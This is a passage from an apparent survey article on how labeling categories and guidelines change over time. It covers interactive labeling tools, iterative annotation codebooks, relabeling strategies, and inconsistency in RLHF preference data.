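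In a separate study, nine people had an hour to sort 19,348 business reviews by type of business, and they had to come up with the types themselves. The reviews covered nine types, and participants found 81 per cent of these types on average. Six of the nine participants said afterwards that their final labels were different or very different from the ones they had guessed before starting. This is a useful observation about how people's categories develop, though it concerns which labels they needed more than what any one label meant.

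Participants gave ELA an average usability score of 85 out of 100. But the lists they wrote were not much easier to interpret than those produced by a standard algorithm that finds topics without human help. When outside raters tried to match the lists to types of business, their agreement was 0.74 for the participants' lists and 0.72 for the algorithm's. Felix and colleagues had expected a larger difference. They didn't compare ELA with structured labeling, so we don't know which tool people would use more consistently.

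People refining categories can also get help from others. Park and colleagues (2024) built DynamicLabels, a tool in which machine-learning practitioners revise a set of labels using feedback and suggestions from crowdworkers. Sixteen people tried it on two datasets, and the feedback helped them notice conflicts and edge cases they might otherwise have overlooked. Practitioners still decide on the final labels themselves.

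### A classifier in half an hour

Lists of words don't work well for photos, and sorting thousands of photos into groups takes a long time. In *Agile Modeling*, Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) wanted to let anyone build an image classifier for a subjective concept in less than half an hour. Their standard example was "gourmet tuna". A graduate student may think a good tuna sandwich qualifies, while a sushi chef may disagree.

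The user types a few phrases that describe the concept, and perhaps some that describe what it isn't, such as "canned tuna". The system retrieves images that match the phrases, and the user marks 100 of them as positive or negative. The system uses these labels to train a small classifier on top of a large pretrained model. Then it searches 10 million unlabeled images for the ones the classifier scores as most uncertain, with a probability closest to 50 per cent. The user labels another 100, the system retrains, and so on for five rounds.

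Fourteen volunteers each built a classifier for a different concept, which took 24 minutes on average. Stretcu and colleagues compared the classifiers with a baseline that measured how well an image matched the name of the concept. They scored both by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if a classifier ranks the images the user would accept above the others. After five minutes of the user's time, the classifiers scored at least 3 per cent higher than the baseline, and after 24 minutes they scored 16 per cent higher.

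The study also shows how much a concept's definition can depend on the person who holds it. On the seven concepts that were hardest for the baseline, classifiers trained on 600 labels from the user outperformed those trained on 3,000 labels from crowdworkers, even though the users had written the crowdworkers' instructions and included notes on difficult cases. The users also labeled the test images, so the test measures agreement with the user, and the crowdworkers' labels may still have been sensible.

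One user had to define "stop sign" and accepted only real signs in traffic, ruling out drawings, stickers and posters. The cat labeler had to make the same decision about the café window. If the user had made this decision in the fourth round, posters from earlier rounds would have kept their old labels, because none of the procedure's five steps has the user review them. Those labels would still have been used for training, since every round trains on all the labels so far. Users also took a median of 1.7 seconds per image, which is enough time to recognize a zebra but leaves little time to think about what counts as a stop sign.

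*Modeling Collaborator* (Toubal, Avinash and colleagues, 2024) then handed most of the labeling to language models. The user names the concept and may also describe it, and a language model turns this into simple questions, such as "is the food tuna?". A second model answers the questions for each image, and another writes a caption. The language model uses the answers and caption to label the image positive or negative, with an explanation. The user labels only about 100 images, as a check. Toubal and colleagues estimate that Agile Modeling needs about 2,000 labels from the user, which is more than the 600 training labels in its user study.

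The written description works much like a list of terms in ELA, since the model can apply one version of it to every image. However, the user now looks at far fewer images. If people work out what they mean by seeing awkward cases, they may do less of that thinking when they label less, and the model will have to fill the gaps in the description by itself. This can be unreliable. When Toubal and colleagues asked an image model about the same plate of tuna in three slightly different ways, it answered that the dish was not gourmet, that it could be, and that it wasn't sure.

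### Letting a language model find the boundary

Wang and colleagues designed Agile Deliberation to get people to think through their concepts again. They interviewed five professional content moderators and studied twenty definitions that moderators had written. The moderators usually began by dividing a concept into parts, then searched for images that the definition didn't settle. They found the search slow and frustrating, because an image that looks similar to the last borderline case is often not borderline itself.

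The tool takes over the search. At the start, a language model proposes subcategories, and the user decides which ones belong. For "healthy food", these might include smoothies, raw ingredients, or people cooking. The model then writes queries for borderline cases, such as salads with heavy mayonnaise, and the system groups the images it finds into clusters. In round t, it picks the cluster m with the highest value of

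μ̂(m) + β√(log t / n(m))

where μ̂(m) is how useful the cluster has been so far, n(m) is how often the user has already seen it, and β controls how much weight the system gives to neglected clusters. A cluster counts as useful if it exposes errors in the classifier or gets a lot of comments from the user. From the chosen cluster, the system selects more than five images that raise the same question, for example how much creamy sauce a healthy salad may have.

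The user labels these images and sees the classifier's answer beside each label. Where the two disagree, the user explains why in ordinary language. A language model drafts several new versions of the definition, and the system keeps the one whose classifier agrees best with all the labels so far. The user can edit that definition before the next round.

Nine people without moderation experience took part in the evaluation. In one session they used Agile Deliberation, and in the other they searched for images and wrote the definition by hand. Each participant worked on a different concept in each session, either healthy food or "paid to play", which covers clickbait images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. After about 45 minutes of work, participants labeled 200 test images. The scores below are F₁ scores, which combine the share of accepted images that fit the concept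 with the share of fitting images that the classifier accepts, and a perfect score is 1.

| Concept | Tool | Short description only | Modeling Collaborator | Participant's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play | Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Paid to play | By hand | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Healthy food | Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Healthy food | By hand | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

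Definitions from Agile Deliberation scored 0.11 and 0.10 higher than the short description, while those written by hand scored 0.08 higher for one concept and 0.03 lower for the other. The healthy-food comparison is hard to interpret because the short description scored 0.82 with the people who worked by hand and 0.48 with those who used Agile Deliberation. The first group seem to have had a fairly conventional idea of healthy food, since the short description suited them so well, and this left little room for improvement. With nine sessions per tool, spread over two concepts, a few unusual participants could cause this kind of difference.

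Wang and colleagues also tried the finished definitions on two other image models. Agile Deliberation still helped for both concepts, but for "paid to play", the definitions written by hand now improved results more on both models (0.15 against 0.06 on the smaller one, and 0.12 against 0.10 on the larger).

There is better evidence that the tool made the work easier, because each participant tried both methods. They reported less effort (3.11 against 4.67 on the survey scale) and less stress or annoyance (1.67 against 3.00), and all nine preferred Agile Deliberation. But they didn't find it noticeably easier to write a comprehensive definition (4.11 against 4.00). The study tested the tool as a whole, so it can't show whether the borderline images or the automatic rewriting helped more. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and the small number of participants.

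The tool also makes an odd assumption when it chooses a definition. It scores each draft against the labels from every round, without discounting the old ones. Suppose someone accepts six salads with creamy sauce, then reconsiders and rejects the next four. They have also accepted ten other images and rejected another ten, and every draft classifies those twenty correctly. A draft that allows creamy sauces has an F₁ of 0.89, while one that excludes them has 0.77. The tool would keep the rule that the person has just abandoned, unless they noticed and corrected the text.

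Showing all the creamy salads in one batch makes this less likely, because the user can settle the question before moving on. Structured labeling has a similar advantage, since the posters sit together in a group. But a user who changes their mind about sauces two rounds later would, like the cat labeler, have old labels that nobody has told the system to ignore. A simple remedy would be to show the user the old labels that contradict the latest draft and ask which ones they still agree with.

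The test scores also don't show whether the definition came closer to what participants wanted or participants came to see healthy food the way the classifier does. Either change would raise the score, because participants labeled the test images themselves after spending 45 minutes looking at the classifier's answers and reasons. To separate the two, participants could label some borderline images before they start and again a week after they finish. If their answers moved towards the classifier's in cases they never discussed with it, part of the improvement would come from a change in their own judgment.

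## Many labelers and changing guidelines

Structured labeling and its successors help people who define their own categories. In a larger project, the requester writes guidelines, and dozens or thousands of labelers apply them to items the requester never saw. When labelers find a case the guidelines don't cover, someone has to settle how to label it, and the answer usually goes into the next version. Labels made under the old version stay in the dataset until someone decides what to do with them.

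A revised rule is written down for everyone to read, unlike the cat labeler's private change of mind, but labelers may hear of it late or in garbled form. One participant in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) said that manufacturers define the requirements but may not share them directly with suppliers, and that the instructions are "incomplete or altered" when they reach the labelers.

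Careful preparation doesn't necessarily prevent revisions. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes an attempt to relabel ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photos in 1,000 classes. The team assumed that they could use earlier studies of the dataset's faults to write reliable guidelines in advance, and that trained in-house labelers could follow them. But labelers kept raising new edge cases in their group chat, and the team changed class names and definitions midway through the work. The team also introduced new attributes and then had to add them to finished labels.

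### Revising the guidelines in rounds

Many projects plan for this. Several people label the same small set of items, discuss their disagreements, and rewrite the guidelines before labeling another set. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) says two rounds are usually enough and recommends a kappa of at least 0.8 between labelers before anyone starts on the full dataset.

For *Concept Annotation for Intelligent Textbooks*, Wang, Chau and colleagues (2020) hired three experts to mark every technical concept in the first 16 chapters of a textbook on search engines. The initial codebook (another name for label guidelines) had one definition and two examples. Each week the experts spent two or three hours marking a chapter independently, then about as long discussing their disagreements and writing rules for the next chapter.

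After two rounds, the team found that the experts disagreed mainly because they had missed concepts that they agreed should count. More rules would not have helped, so the team added a step in which all three experts checked one another's answers for concepts they had missed, then discussed only the remaining disagreements. Over the 16 chapters, discussion raised the number of concepts that all three had marked from 2,647 to 3,175.

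The finished codebook has ten rules. Five were added in the first three rounds and none after the ninth. Some are about grammar, such as the rule that "boolean and proximity queries" contains two concepts. Others reverse an earlier decision. Under a rule from the first round, the abbreviation of a concept is also a concept, but under one from the sixth, labelers ignore abbreviations in brackets, such as the "idf" in "inverse document frequency (idf)". By then the experts had finished five chapters, and the procedure has no step for returning to them. The same kind of abbreviation may therefore count as a concept in chapter 4 and not in chapter 10, even though the experts followed the rules both times.

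Wang, Chau and colleagues suggest that the codebook may be sufficiently complete because no new rules appeared after round 9. That is plausible for one textbook, since seven more chapters raised no new question that the experts thought worth a rule. A short pilot gives much weaker evidence. If a certain kind of boundary case makes up a share q of the items, the chance that it never appears among n pilot items is

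(1 − q)ⁿ

*EvidenceOutcomes* (2025), a project that labeled the results of clinical trials, refined its guidelines on 132 abstracts, in batches of 10, 30 and 92, before version 1. A boundary case that occurs in one abstract out of 200 has about a 52 per cent chance of not appearing in a pilot of that size, but would appear about 50 times in a collection of 10,000. High agreement in the pilot doesn't show that the guidelines cover such a case, because the labelers may not have seen it. The team made three more changes after finishing the labels, which led to version 2. Under one of these changes, labelers include the words "from baseline" in an outcome only if it also contains a phrase such as "change in".

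Some label boundaries can't be fully defined in writing. *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (2026) describes how people who stutter helped write guidelines for labeling stuttered speech. They made the definitions more precise, for instance by changing "elongated sound" to "elongated syllable". But when they reviewed the labels, a gap remained between what speakers experience and what a listener can hear. Better guidelines can't close that gap for a labeler who has only the recording.

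### Talking to the labelers

Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator in the Loop*, put much of their effort into discussions with labelers. They wanted to label online comments for qualities that help or hinder conversation across social divides, such as curiosity and moral outrage. In a pilot with 40 crowdworkers, agreement between labelers was poor, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.09 to 0.25 across these qualities. After they refined the definitions, the range rose to 0.12 to 0.43 in another pilot.

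For the main work, the researchers hired two groups of four people through a staffing agency. Each group had three 90-minute training sessions, in which the labelers tried out examples and argued about them, and the researchers rewrote definitions that proved hard to apply. The definitions stayed the same after the training. The groups then labeled 11,973 comments over ten weeks and met weekly to discuss difficult examples.

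The researchers compared the result with an earlier dataset of similar size. The crowdworkers for that dataset had followed a template and could not discuss it with the people who wrote it.

| Quality | Earlier crowd labels (alpha) | Labelers who met weekly (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive | 0.314 | 0.435 |
| Curiosity | 0.193 | 0.625 |
| Empathy | 0.217 | 0.442 |
| Alienation | 0.309 | 0.544 |
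| Moral outrage | 0.300 | 0.532 |

Agreement was 0.248 higher on average, but it is hard to say how much of this came from the discussions. The new labelers had also passed an interview, got regular feedback on their results, and received a bonus at the end. The comments were also different, because the researchers had used a model to select ones that were likely to show the qualities they were looking for. Alpha tends to be low when a label is rare. The researchers noticed this in weeks when most comments were toxic and hardly any showed reasoning or compassion. The labelers strained to find examples, and agreement on those qualities fell.

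Labelers who discuss examples every week can also come to agree on a mistake. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues acknowledge that alpha measures agreement among labelers, not the quality of their labels. None of the labelers who answered the demographic survey identified as politically centrist or right of center, so they may have shared some views of what counts as outrage before the first meeting.

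Weeks after the work began, the labelers were still finding new difficulties in definitions that no longer changed. One later said that they had to devise more specific definitions as the project went on. The groups may therefore have interpreted the guidelines differently in week 9 than in week 2, even though the official wording was the same. Such a change would be concept evolution in a group, and a requester who checked only the version number of the guidelines would miss it.

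### Postponing the decision with Revolt

*Revolt*, which Joseph Chee Chang, Saleema Amershi and Ece Kamar published in 2017, doesn't require detailed guidelines. Disagreements among labelers reveal cases such as cartoon cats, so the requester doesn't have to anticipate them and can decide about them afterwards.

The work has three stages. In the Vote stage, several crowdworkers label each item independently, knowing little more than that the category is "cat". Items they agree on get that label. The rest go to the Explain stage, where the labelers write a short reason for their answer, such as "this is a drawing". In the Categorize stage, they read one another's reasons and sort the contested items into named groups. The requester then receives the items labeled as cats, the items labeled as not cats, and a few contested groups, such as "cartoon cats", and decides whether each group counts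 as cats.

This is much like structured labeling, except that a crowd creates the groups, and only for items its members disagreed about. In experiments, *Revolt* produced high-quality labels without guidelines, but cost more than traditional crowd labeling. Chang, Amershi and Kamar also tried a variant in which the crowdworkers didn't collaborate, and found that it gave less accurate labels for more money.

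The extra work can be worthwhile if the requester later changes the category. Suppose three people label each of 1,000 photos and disagree about 100 of them. Both methods need 3,000 votes, but Revolt also needs 300 explanations and 300 sorting decisions. If each of these takes as long as three votes, Revolt's total is equivalent to 4,800 votes, 60 per cent more than the ordinary method. But if the requester then changed the rule about cartoons, the ordinary method might require labeling every photo again, for a total of 6,000 votes, while with Revolt the requester would only have to move one group.

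The method depends on the labelers disagreeing about the right things. If a share p of all labelers would count cartoons as cats, the chance that three randomly chosen labelers all agree about cartoons is

p³ + (1 − p)³

The chance that three randomly chosen labelers agree on whether a cartoon counts as a cat is 25 per cent if opinion is evenly split, and 52 per cent if four out of five labelers would accept cartoons. If a different group of three labels each batch, then in the second case about half of the batches would contain cartoons labeled "cat" without anyone raising a question, and a requester who wanted only real cats would never hear about them. Checking a sample of the items with unanimous votes would reveal the problem with little effort.

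### A changed rule or a changed labeler

Labels can become inconsistent because a labeler starts applying the same guidelines differently over time, or because the guidelines change while the labeler follows them consistently. These two causes are easy to confuse in a finished dataset, and they need different fixes.

Schipper (2026), in *Eight reports, one bar*, gives an example of drift under fixed rules. Tim Schipper was a judge at a three-day AI safety event and had eight reports to assess, seven of them in one evening. Schipper expected to judge the seventh report by a different standard from the first, so he wrote down four things before starting and later checked the scores with a script. The check showed that the standard had dropped by three quarters of a level. Few judges would think to check for this, but the example covers only one judge and a handful of reports.

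When the requester issues a new rule, labels should change at about the same time for all labelers, and mainly on the items the rule covers. Drift has no official date and usually differs from person to person. In practice the two patterns overlap, because people take time to learn a new rule, and an announcement may prompt them to reread all the guidelines and notice other mistakes they had been making.

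A requester can separate labeler drift from the effect of new guidelines by having people relabel some old items shortly before a new version comes out. Suppose moderators judged 100 posts in March under version 1 and marked 40 for removal. In late June, still under version 1, they judge the same posts again and mark 46. In July they read version 2, judge the posts a third time, and mark 58. The count rose by 6 before the moderators saw version 2, so comparing only March with July would wrongly attribute all 18 additional removals to the new rule. Rechecking only the posts that the new rule covers would probably leave most of that drift in the data.

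The timing matters because people can't forget version 2 once they have read it. Keeping a few moderators on version 1 throughout July would help show whether judging the posts a third time makes a difference by itself.

All of this depends on recording which version of the guidelines each labeler used. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), written for a project on Chinese court decisions, requires version control for the guidelines, the labels and the records of how people resolved their disagreements. Every label can then be traced to the rules used to assign it, and every major rule change has a date and a stated scope.

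Projects that want a clean dataset often discard the history of their labels and guidelines. *PrionNER* (2026), a collection of labeled texts about prion diseases, lists several rules that changed. At first, labelers didn't mark "brain" as an anatomical location or "died" as a complication, but the final guidelines require both. The team applied the final rules throughout, which helps anyone training a model on the data. However, it didn't keep the two labelers' separate versions of the training set, so it couldn't compare how each had used the labels. The list of changed rules is a useful substitute that many datasets lack.

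### Search raters and language models

In large companies, the guidelines can keep changing for as long as the product exists. Google uses scores from contract raters in bulk to test and train its search ranking systems, not to move individual pages up or down. Rijo (2026) puts the number of raters at about 16,000 in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines*.

Google publishes and revises the raters' manual. For years it told raters to consider a page's expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness. In December 2022, it added experience, such as whether the writer of a product review has used the product. This was partly a new name, since ordinary life experience could already count as "everyday expertise" in earlier editions. In January 2025, Google made a more definite change, telling raters to give the lowest rating to pages whose main content is almost entirely copied or AI-generated,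 with little effort or added value. A rater who gave such a page a middling score in 2021 might now have to give the same page the lowest.

Changes to the rating guidelines matter less for a search engine than for an archive, because Google can keep collecting new ratings. But they make comparisons over time difficult. If the average rating of search results fell between 2021 and 2025, the results might have gotten worse, or the manual might have become stricter. To find out, Google could ask raters to apply the current manual to a saved set of results from 2021.

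Developers of language models have the same problem with preference datasets. In the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that their instructions to labelers evolved over the project as they came to understand better what they wanted to measure. One change was deliberate. Labelers who produced the training data had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, while those who judged the final models had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The paper explains that a different priority in training would have required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse, which the team left for later. (The paper also reports how often its labelers agreed with one another.)

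The order of priorities makes no difference to most requests, such as one for a poem about frogs. But if a user asks for help with something harmful, a training labeler could prefer the answer that complies and an evaluation labeler the answer that refuses, even if both label consistently. Researchers who later pooled the two sets of labels would be mixing two definitions of a better answer, which would matter most when safety is at stake.

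Tong Mu and colleagues at OpenAI warn in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) that adding or relabeling data can be costly whenever a developer wants different safety behavior. They also describe a case where the instructions weren't specific enough. When labelers compared answers to people who mentioned self-harm, some favored those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't have helped users in other countries. Fixing this with human labels would have required collecting the judgments again.

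Their alternative splits a policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a brief apology" or "is judgmental". A language model estimates whether each statement is true, and the training reward for an answer c to a prompt p is

R(p, c) = R_helpful(p, c) + Σ wᵢφᵢ(p, c)

where R_helpful comes from a reward model trained for helpfulness, φᵢ is the language model's verdict on statement i, and wᵢ is the weight of that statement. If the developer decides that refusals should no longer include an apology, it can change the desired behavior and fit the weights again without asking people to compare thousands of answers. On a measure that balances safety against needless refusals, this method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a baseline that used human feedback.

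The method still needs some human labels to check the language model's verdicts. These labels stay valid when the developer changes a weight, but if the developer redefines "judgmental", the labels for that statement go out of date.

Raters may experience guideline changes as a stream of new orders. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported on contractors who rated answers from Google's Gemini models. They had been allowed to skip questions outside their expertise, but under new instructions they had to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the knowledge. This changed who might judge an answer, but not the definition of a good one. A high score for a medical answer no longer necessarily came from someone who felt able to assess it.

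In September 2025, a rater told the Guardian that the rules had forbidden a model to use racial slurs at all, but since February had allowed it to repeat a slur that the user had written. An output that should have failed in January could therefore pass in March. This is one worker's account, and it doesn't cover what happened to labels assigned under the old rule. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States, lists unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among the workers' problems, and both would make it harder to keep up with new rules.

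### Keep, discard or relabel

When the guidelines change, the requester can keep the old labels, throw them away, or pay people to redo them. The best choice depends on whether the old labels have become false or merely imprecise.

In *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies*, Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2022) studied imprecise labels. In their experiments, a dataset begins with broad classes such as "dog" and later needs narrower ones such as individual breeds. The requester can afford a fixed number of new labels and must choose between relabeling the old photos and labeling new ones.

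Models trained only on the new labels did about equally well whether those labels were for new photos or old ones. On a collection of wildlife photos whose classes grew from 123 to 810, accuracy was 73.6 per cent with new photos and 71.3 per cent with relabeled ones. But a requester who labels new photos still has the old ones, and these were very useful.

| Training data for the wildlife model | Accuracy |
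|---|---|
| 50,000 new photos with narrow labels | 73.6% |
| The same, plus 50,000 old photos with broad labels | 83.0% |
| The same, also using the relation between broad and narrow labels | 84.3% |
| All 100,000 photos with narrow labels | 84.5% |

The relation between the labels works as follows. If an old photo has the label "dog", the model computes

P(dog) = Σ P(breed), summed over all breeds of dog

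and training raises this sum. Suppose the model gives the photo a probability of 0.5 for beagle, 0.3 for poodle and 0.2 for a kind of cat. P(dog) is then 0.8, and training pushes the remaining 0.2 towards dogs without saying which breed. The model that reached 84.3 per cent also learned from guesses at the breed of each old photo, after the researchers had ruled out breeds that contradict the old label.

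Lin and colleagues conclude that one should always label new data. They assume that labeling an old photo costs the same as labeling a new one, and they leave out the cost of finding new photos. More importantly, they assume that the old labels are still true. This holds for a beagle labeled "dog", which is a dog under both versions of the guidelines. But if the requester decides that cartoons no longer count as cats, the old label on the café window is wrong, not just less specific than the new one, and a model that learns from both will be trained on contradictory labels.

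Results on one of their own datasets, a collection of street scenes called Mapillary, suggest this limit. Its new version split some classes and merged others. Adding the old data still raised the score slightly, from 30.4 to 31.1 on a measure of how well the model outlines objects, but the relation between broad and narrow labels gave no further improvement by itself.

When a guideline revision makes old labels false, the repair that takes the least work is to find the labels it affects. Lamaakal worked out how to do this for rules that a computer can execute. Suppose a platform removes a post if it contains a threat and its target is identifiable, and then revises the definition of "identifiable". Posts without a threat stay up under both definitions, so nobody has to look at them again. If the rule used "or" instead of "and", the posts nobody has to look at again would be those with a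 threat, because they come down under both definitions. An old label is certain to be valid if the other conditions block every way the revised part could affect the outcome.

This works only with a record of how each part of the rule applied to each item. Human labelers usually record just the final answer, "remove" or "keep". A requester who expects the guidelines to change could ask them to answer each part separately, so that revising one part leaves the answers about the others intact. The groups in Revolt and the statements in OpenAI's reward serve a similar purpose.

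On four datasets with artificial revisions, Lamaakal found that a model repaired in this way reached 92.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.8 per cent after relabeling everything. The repair took 179 seconds instead of 993 and reexamined 14.7 per cent of the records. Lamaakal also reports that the method caught 94.6 per cent of the affected records, but this figure is harder to interpret than those for accuracy and time. The proof for the method implies that it should miss none when a computer can execute the rules, and a random 14.7 per cent of the records supposedly included 71.1 per cent of the affected ones, when one would expect about 14.7 per cent.

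Most guidelines written for people contain words that a computer can't execute, such as "judgmental". For such guidelines, Lamaakal suggests having people relabel a small selection of the records affected by the change, chosen mainly where the model is unsure. With 32 new labels, this gave an F₁ score of 89.2 per cent, compared with 85.8 for choosing uncertain records from the whole collection and 83.5 for choosing at random. In practice, it is hard for a requester to tell which records are affected. Those affected by the revised rule about "from baseline" are easy to find by searching for the phrase. But a new understanding of "compassion" might affect almost any comment, so the requester may have to relabel a random sample to see how many labels have changed.

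Discarding the old labels also discards those that are still correct, so it makes most sense when nobody knows which version of the guidelines the old labels followed and new labels are cheap.

### Language models that help write the definition

A language model can apply a new definition to the whole dataset in an afternoon, which makes stale labels much easier to replace, but somebody still has to define the category. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) reviewed research in which language models labeled text and found 13 papers, covering 29 labeling tasks, that didn't attempt to define the concept. One prompt asked for a 1 if a text was offensive and a 0 if it wasn't, without defining "offensive". Only three papers included detailed criteria in their prompts. The review warns that researchers who omit definitions "risk losing control of the concepts they measure".

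Writing a longer definition doesn't always solve this. The review cites a finding by Halterman and Keith (2025) that detailed definitions sometimes made a model's labels less accurate. One possible reason is that the model still partly uses its usual meaning of a familiar word such as "terrorism" when the prompt defines the word differently. Experienced labelers can also keep using their own meaning of a word after being given a new definition.

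A model can also help write the definition. In *Iterative Definition Refinement for Zero-Shot Classification via LLM-Based Semantic Prototype Optimization* (2026), a language model receives the current definitions of some website categories and a correctly labeled example, and rewrites the definitions to fit. Another version of the prompt includes the categories that the classifier most often confuses. The model may not add, merge or split categories, and each definition can have at most two sentences. These limits keep old and new labels comparable, but they leave little room for exceptions, and the textbook codebook needed ten rules for a single category.

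If the websites were labeled under last year's rules, the model will rewrite the definition to match those rules. The same problem can arise in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026), which treats a language model like a newly hired labeler. The model labels some documents using guidelines written for people, software compares its answers with reference labels, and the guidelines change where the two differ. The requester has to update the reference labels by hand before starting such a cycle.

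Other tools leave the decision with the requester and help them see its consequences. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) tested one that shows the results of an old and a new prompt side by side. Participants writing content moderation rules said the comparison helped them with the wording, and seeing varied examples of criticism helped them decide how much to allow. The items whose results differ between the prompts are also the ones whose old labels need attention, so the requester could get a list of items to relabel before the new rule takes effect.

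Models are also useful for checking finished labels. In the ImageNet project, labelers reviewed difficult images that OpenAI's GPT-4o had labeled differently. In about half of the cases, they either admitted a mistake or incorporated the model's answer into their own. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* takes this as evidence that people and models do better together than separately. But some labelers may simply have deferred to a confident answer, in which case the model's version of the category would have entered the dataset without anyone adding it to the guidelines.

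## Inconsistent judgments in preference datasets for language models

An item in a preference dataset is usually a prompt with two answers from language models, and the label records which answer a person thought was better. Even if the guidelines never change, the labeler has to decide how much length, tone, accuracy and caution should count, so their idea of "better" can easily change as they work. Such changes are hard to show because most projects ask each labeler about each pair only once.

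### From comparisons to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes the usual procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and software split each ranking into pairs. The developers then trained a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, to predict which answer in a pair people preferred. They used those scores to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

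The reward model connects scores to choices through the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Answer A wins half the time if the scores are equal, 73 per cent of the time if it is one point ahead, and 88 per cent of the time if it is two points ahead. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding five points to every score does not change these probabilities.

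In training, each comparison adds a penalty of −log σ(r_winner − r_loser), which is small when the model already scores the winner well above the loser. If people choose A over B in a fraction p of comparisons, the average penalty is lowest when σ(r_A − r_B) = p, so the fitted difference in scores is log(p/(1 − p)).

Suppose a user asks how to open a locked car without the key. Answer A gives detailed instructions, and answer B suggests calling a locksmith. A labeler might prefer A 90 per cent of the time when thinking about helpfulness, but only 30 per cent of the time when thinking about harm, because the car might belong to someone else.

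| What the labeler judges by | Chooses A | Fitted score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 90% | 2.20 |
| Harm | 30% | −0.85 |
| Each half the time | 60% | 0.41 |

The fitted difference of 0.41 doesn't match the difference on either criterion. It also isn't the average of the two differences, 0.68, because the formula averages the choices, not the scores. The result also depends on how often the labeler used each criterion. If the labeler judges by helpfulness less than a third of the time, B gets the higher fitted score, even though the labeler's view of each criterion hasn't changed.

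Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, write the general version as an average over the labeler's possible states s:

p̄(A beats B) = E_s[σ(r(A|s) − r(B|s))]

The paper proposes ways to test whether stress changes labelers' judgments, but it has no results yet. Someone who has spent weeks on distressing material might, for instance, start to reward more comforting answers. As with other labeling errors, collecting more labels won't remove such effects if they keep shifting judgments in the same direction.

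A labeler who switches between criteria at random and one who changes criteria once, halfway through the project, can both choose response A 60 per cent of the time and so produce the same reward model. Repeated judgments of the same pair would distinguish them. If the labeler switches at random, any two judgments agree 52 per cent of the time, and changes from A to B are as common as changes from B to A (24 per cent each). If the labeler starts with helpfulness and ends with harm, an early and a late judgment agree only 34 per cent of the time. The choice changes from A to B in 63 per cent of cases and from B to A in only 3 per cent, an asymmetry that McNemar's test would easily detect.

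When a labeler ranks several answers at once, their current criterion affects more comparisons. Ranking nine answers produces 36 comparisons, all of which reflect what the labeler cared about at the time.

### How often labelers agree with one another

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had people compare summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. Labelers agreed with one another 72 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time on a set of comparisons that many of them had judged. Their agreement ranged from about 65 per cent on the hardest comparisons to about 80 per cent on the easiest, and reached about 95 per cent on comparisons they had discussed. Agreement was similar for InstructGPT, where the labelers who produced the training data agreed 72.6 per cent of the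 time and a separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3 per cent of the time.

Another early dataset was HH-RLHF, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic released in 2022. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) count it among the first general preference datasets, which they criticize for weak models and limited quality control.

Later datasets sometimes report much higher agreement, but part of the improvement comes from removing disagreement. In HelpSteer2 (2024), kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the vendor reviewed the labels. HelpSteer3-Preference, which contains more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 labelers, reports a weighted kappa of 0.890. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-point scale. The team kept the three judgments that agreed most closely and dropped the pair if even those were far apart.

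Keeping only the three labels that agree best can produce perfect agreement by chance. If five people each choose between two answers by tossing a coin, at least three of them must make the same choice. The effect is weaker with six steps and sometimes only three labelers, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues also credit strict recruitment for the result. But 0.890 measures agreement among the labels that survived the filter, not between two labelers chosen at random. The filter would also tend to delete evidence of concept evolution, because a labeler whose standard had moved away from everyone else's is likely to give the outlying label.

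Agreement is much lower where researchers keep all the labels. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.428. Kappa was higher for law and regulation (0.503) than for the arts (0.348). A model that always predicted the majority verdict would match a randomly chosen expert about 85 per cent of the time, because the majority verdict varies less than any one expert's. The 71.4 per cent that the paper gives as a practical upper limit for a model trained on these labels is therefore too low.

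Much of the inconsistency in preference labels comes from ties. Five people compared 120 pairs of answers for *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.47. In 63 per cent of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, kappa averaged 0.68. So these labelers disagreed more about how large a difference has to be to count than about which answer was better, and that cutoff could easily shift during a long session.

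### What labelers disagree about

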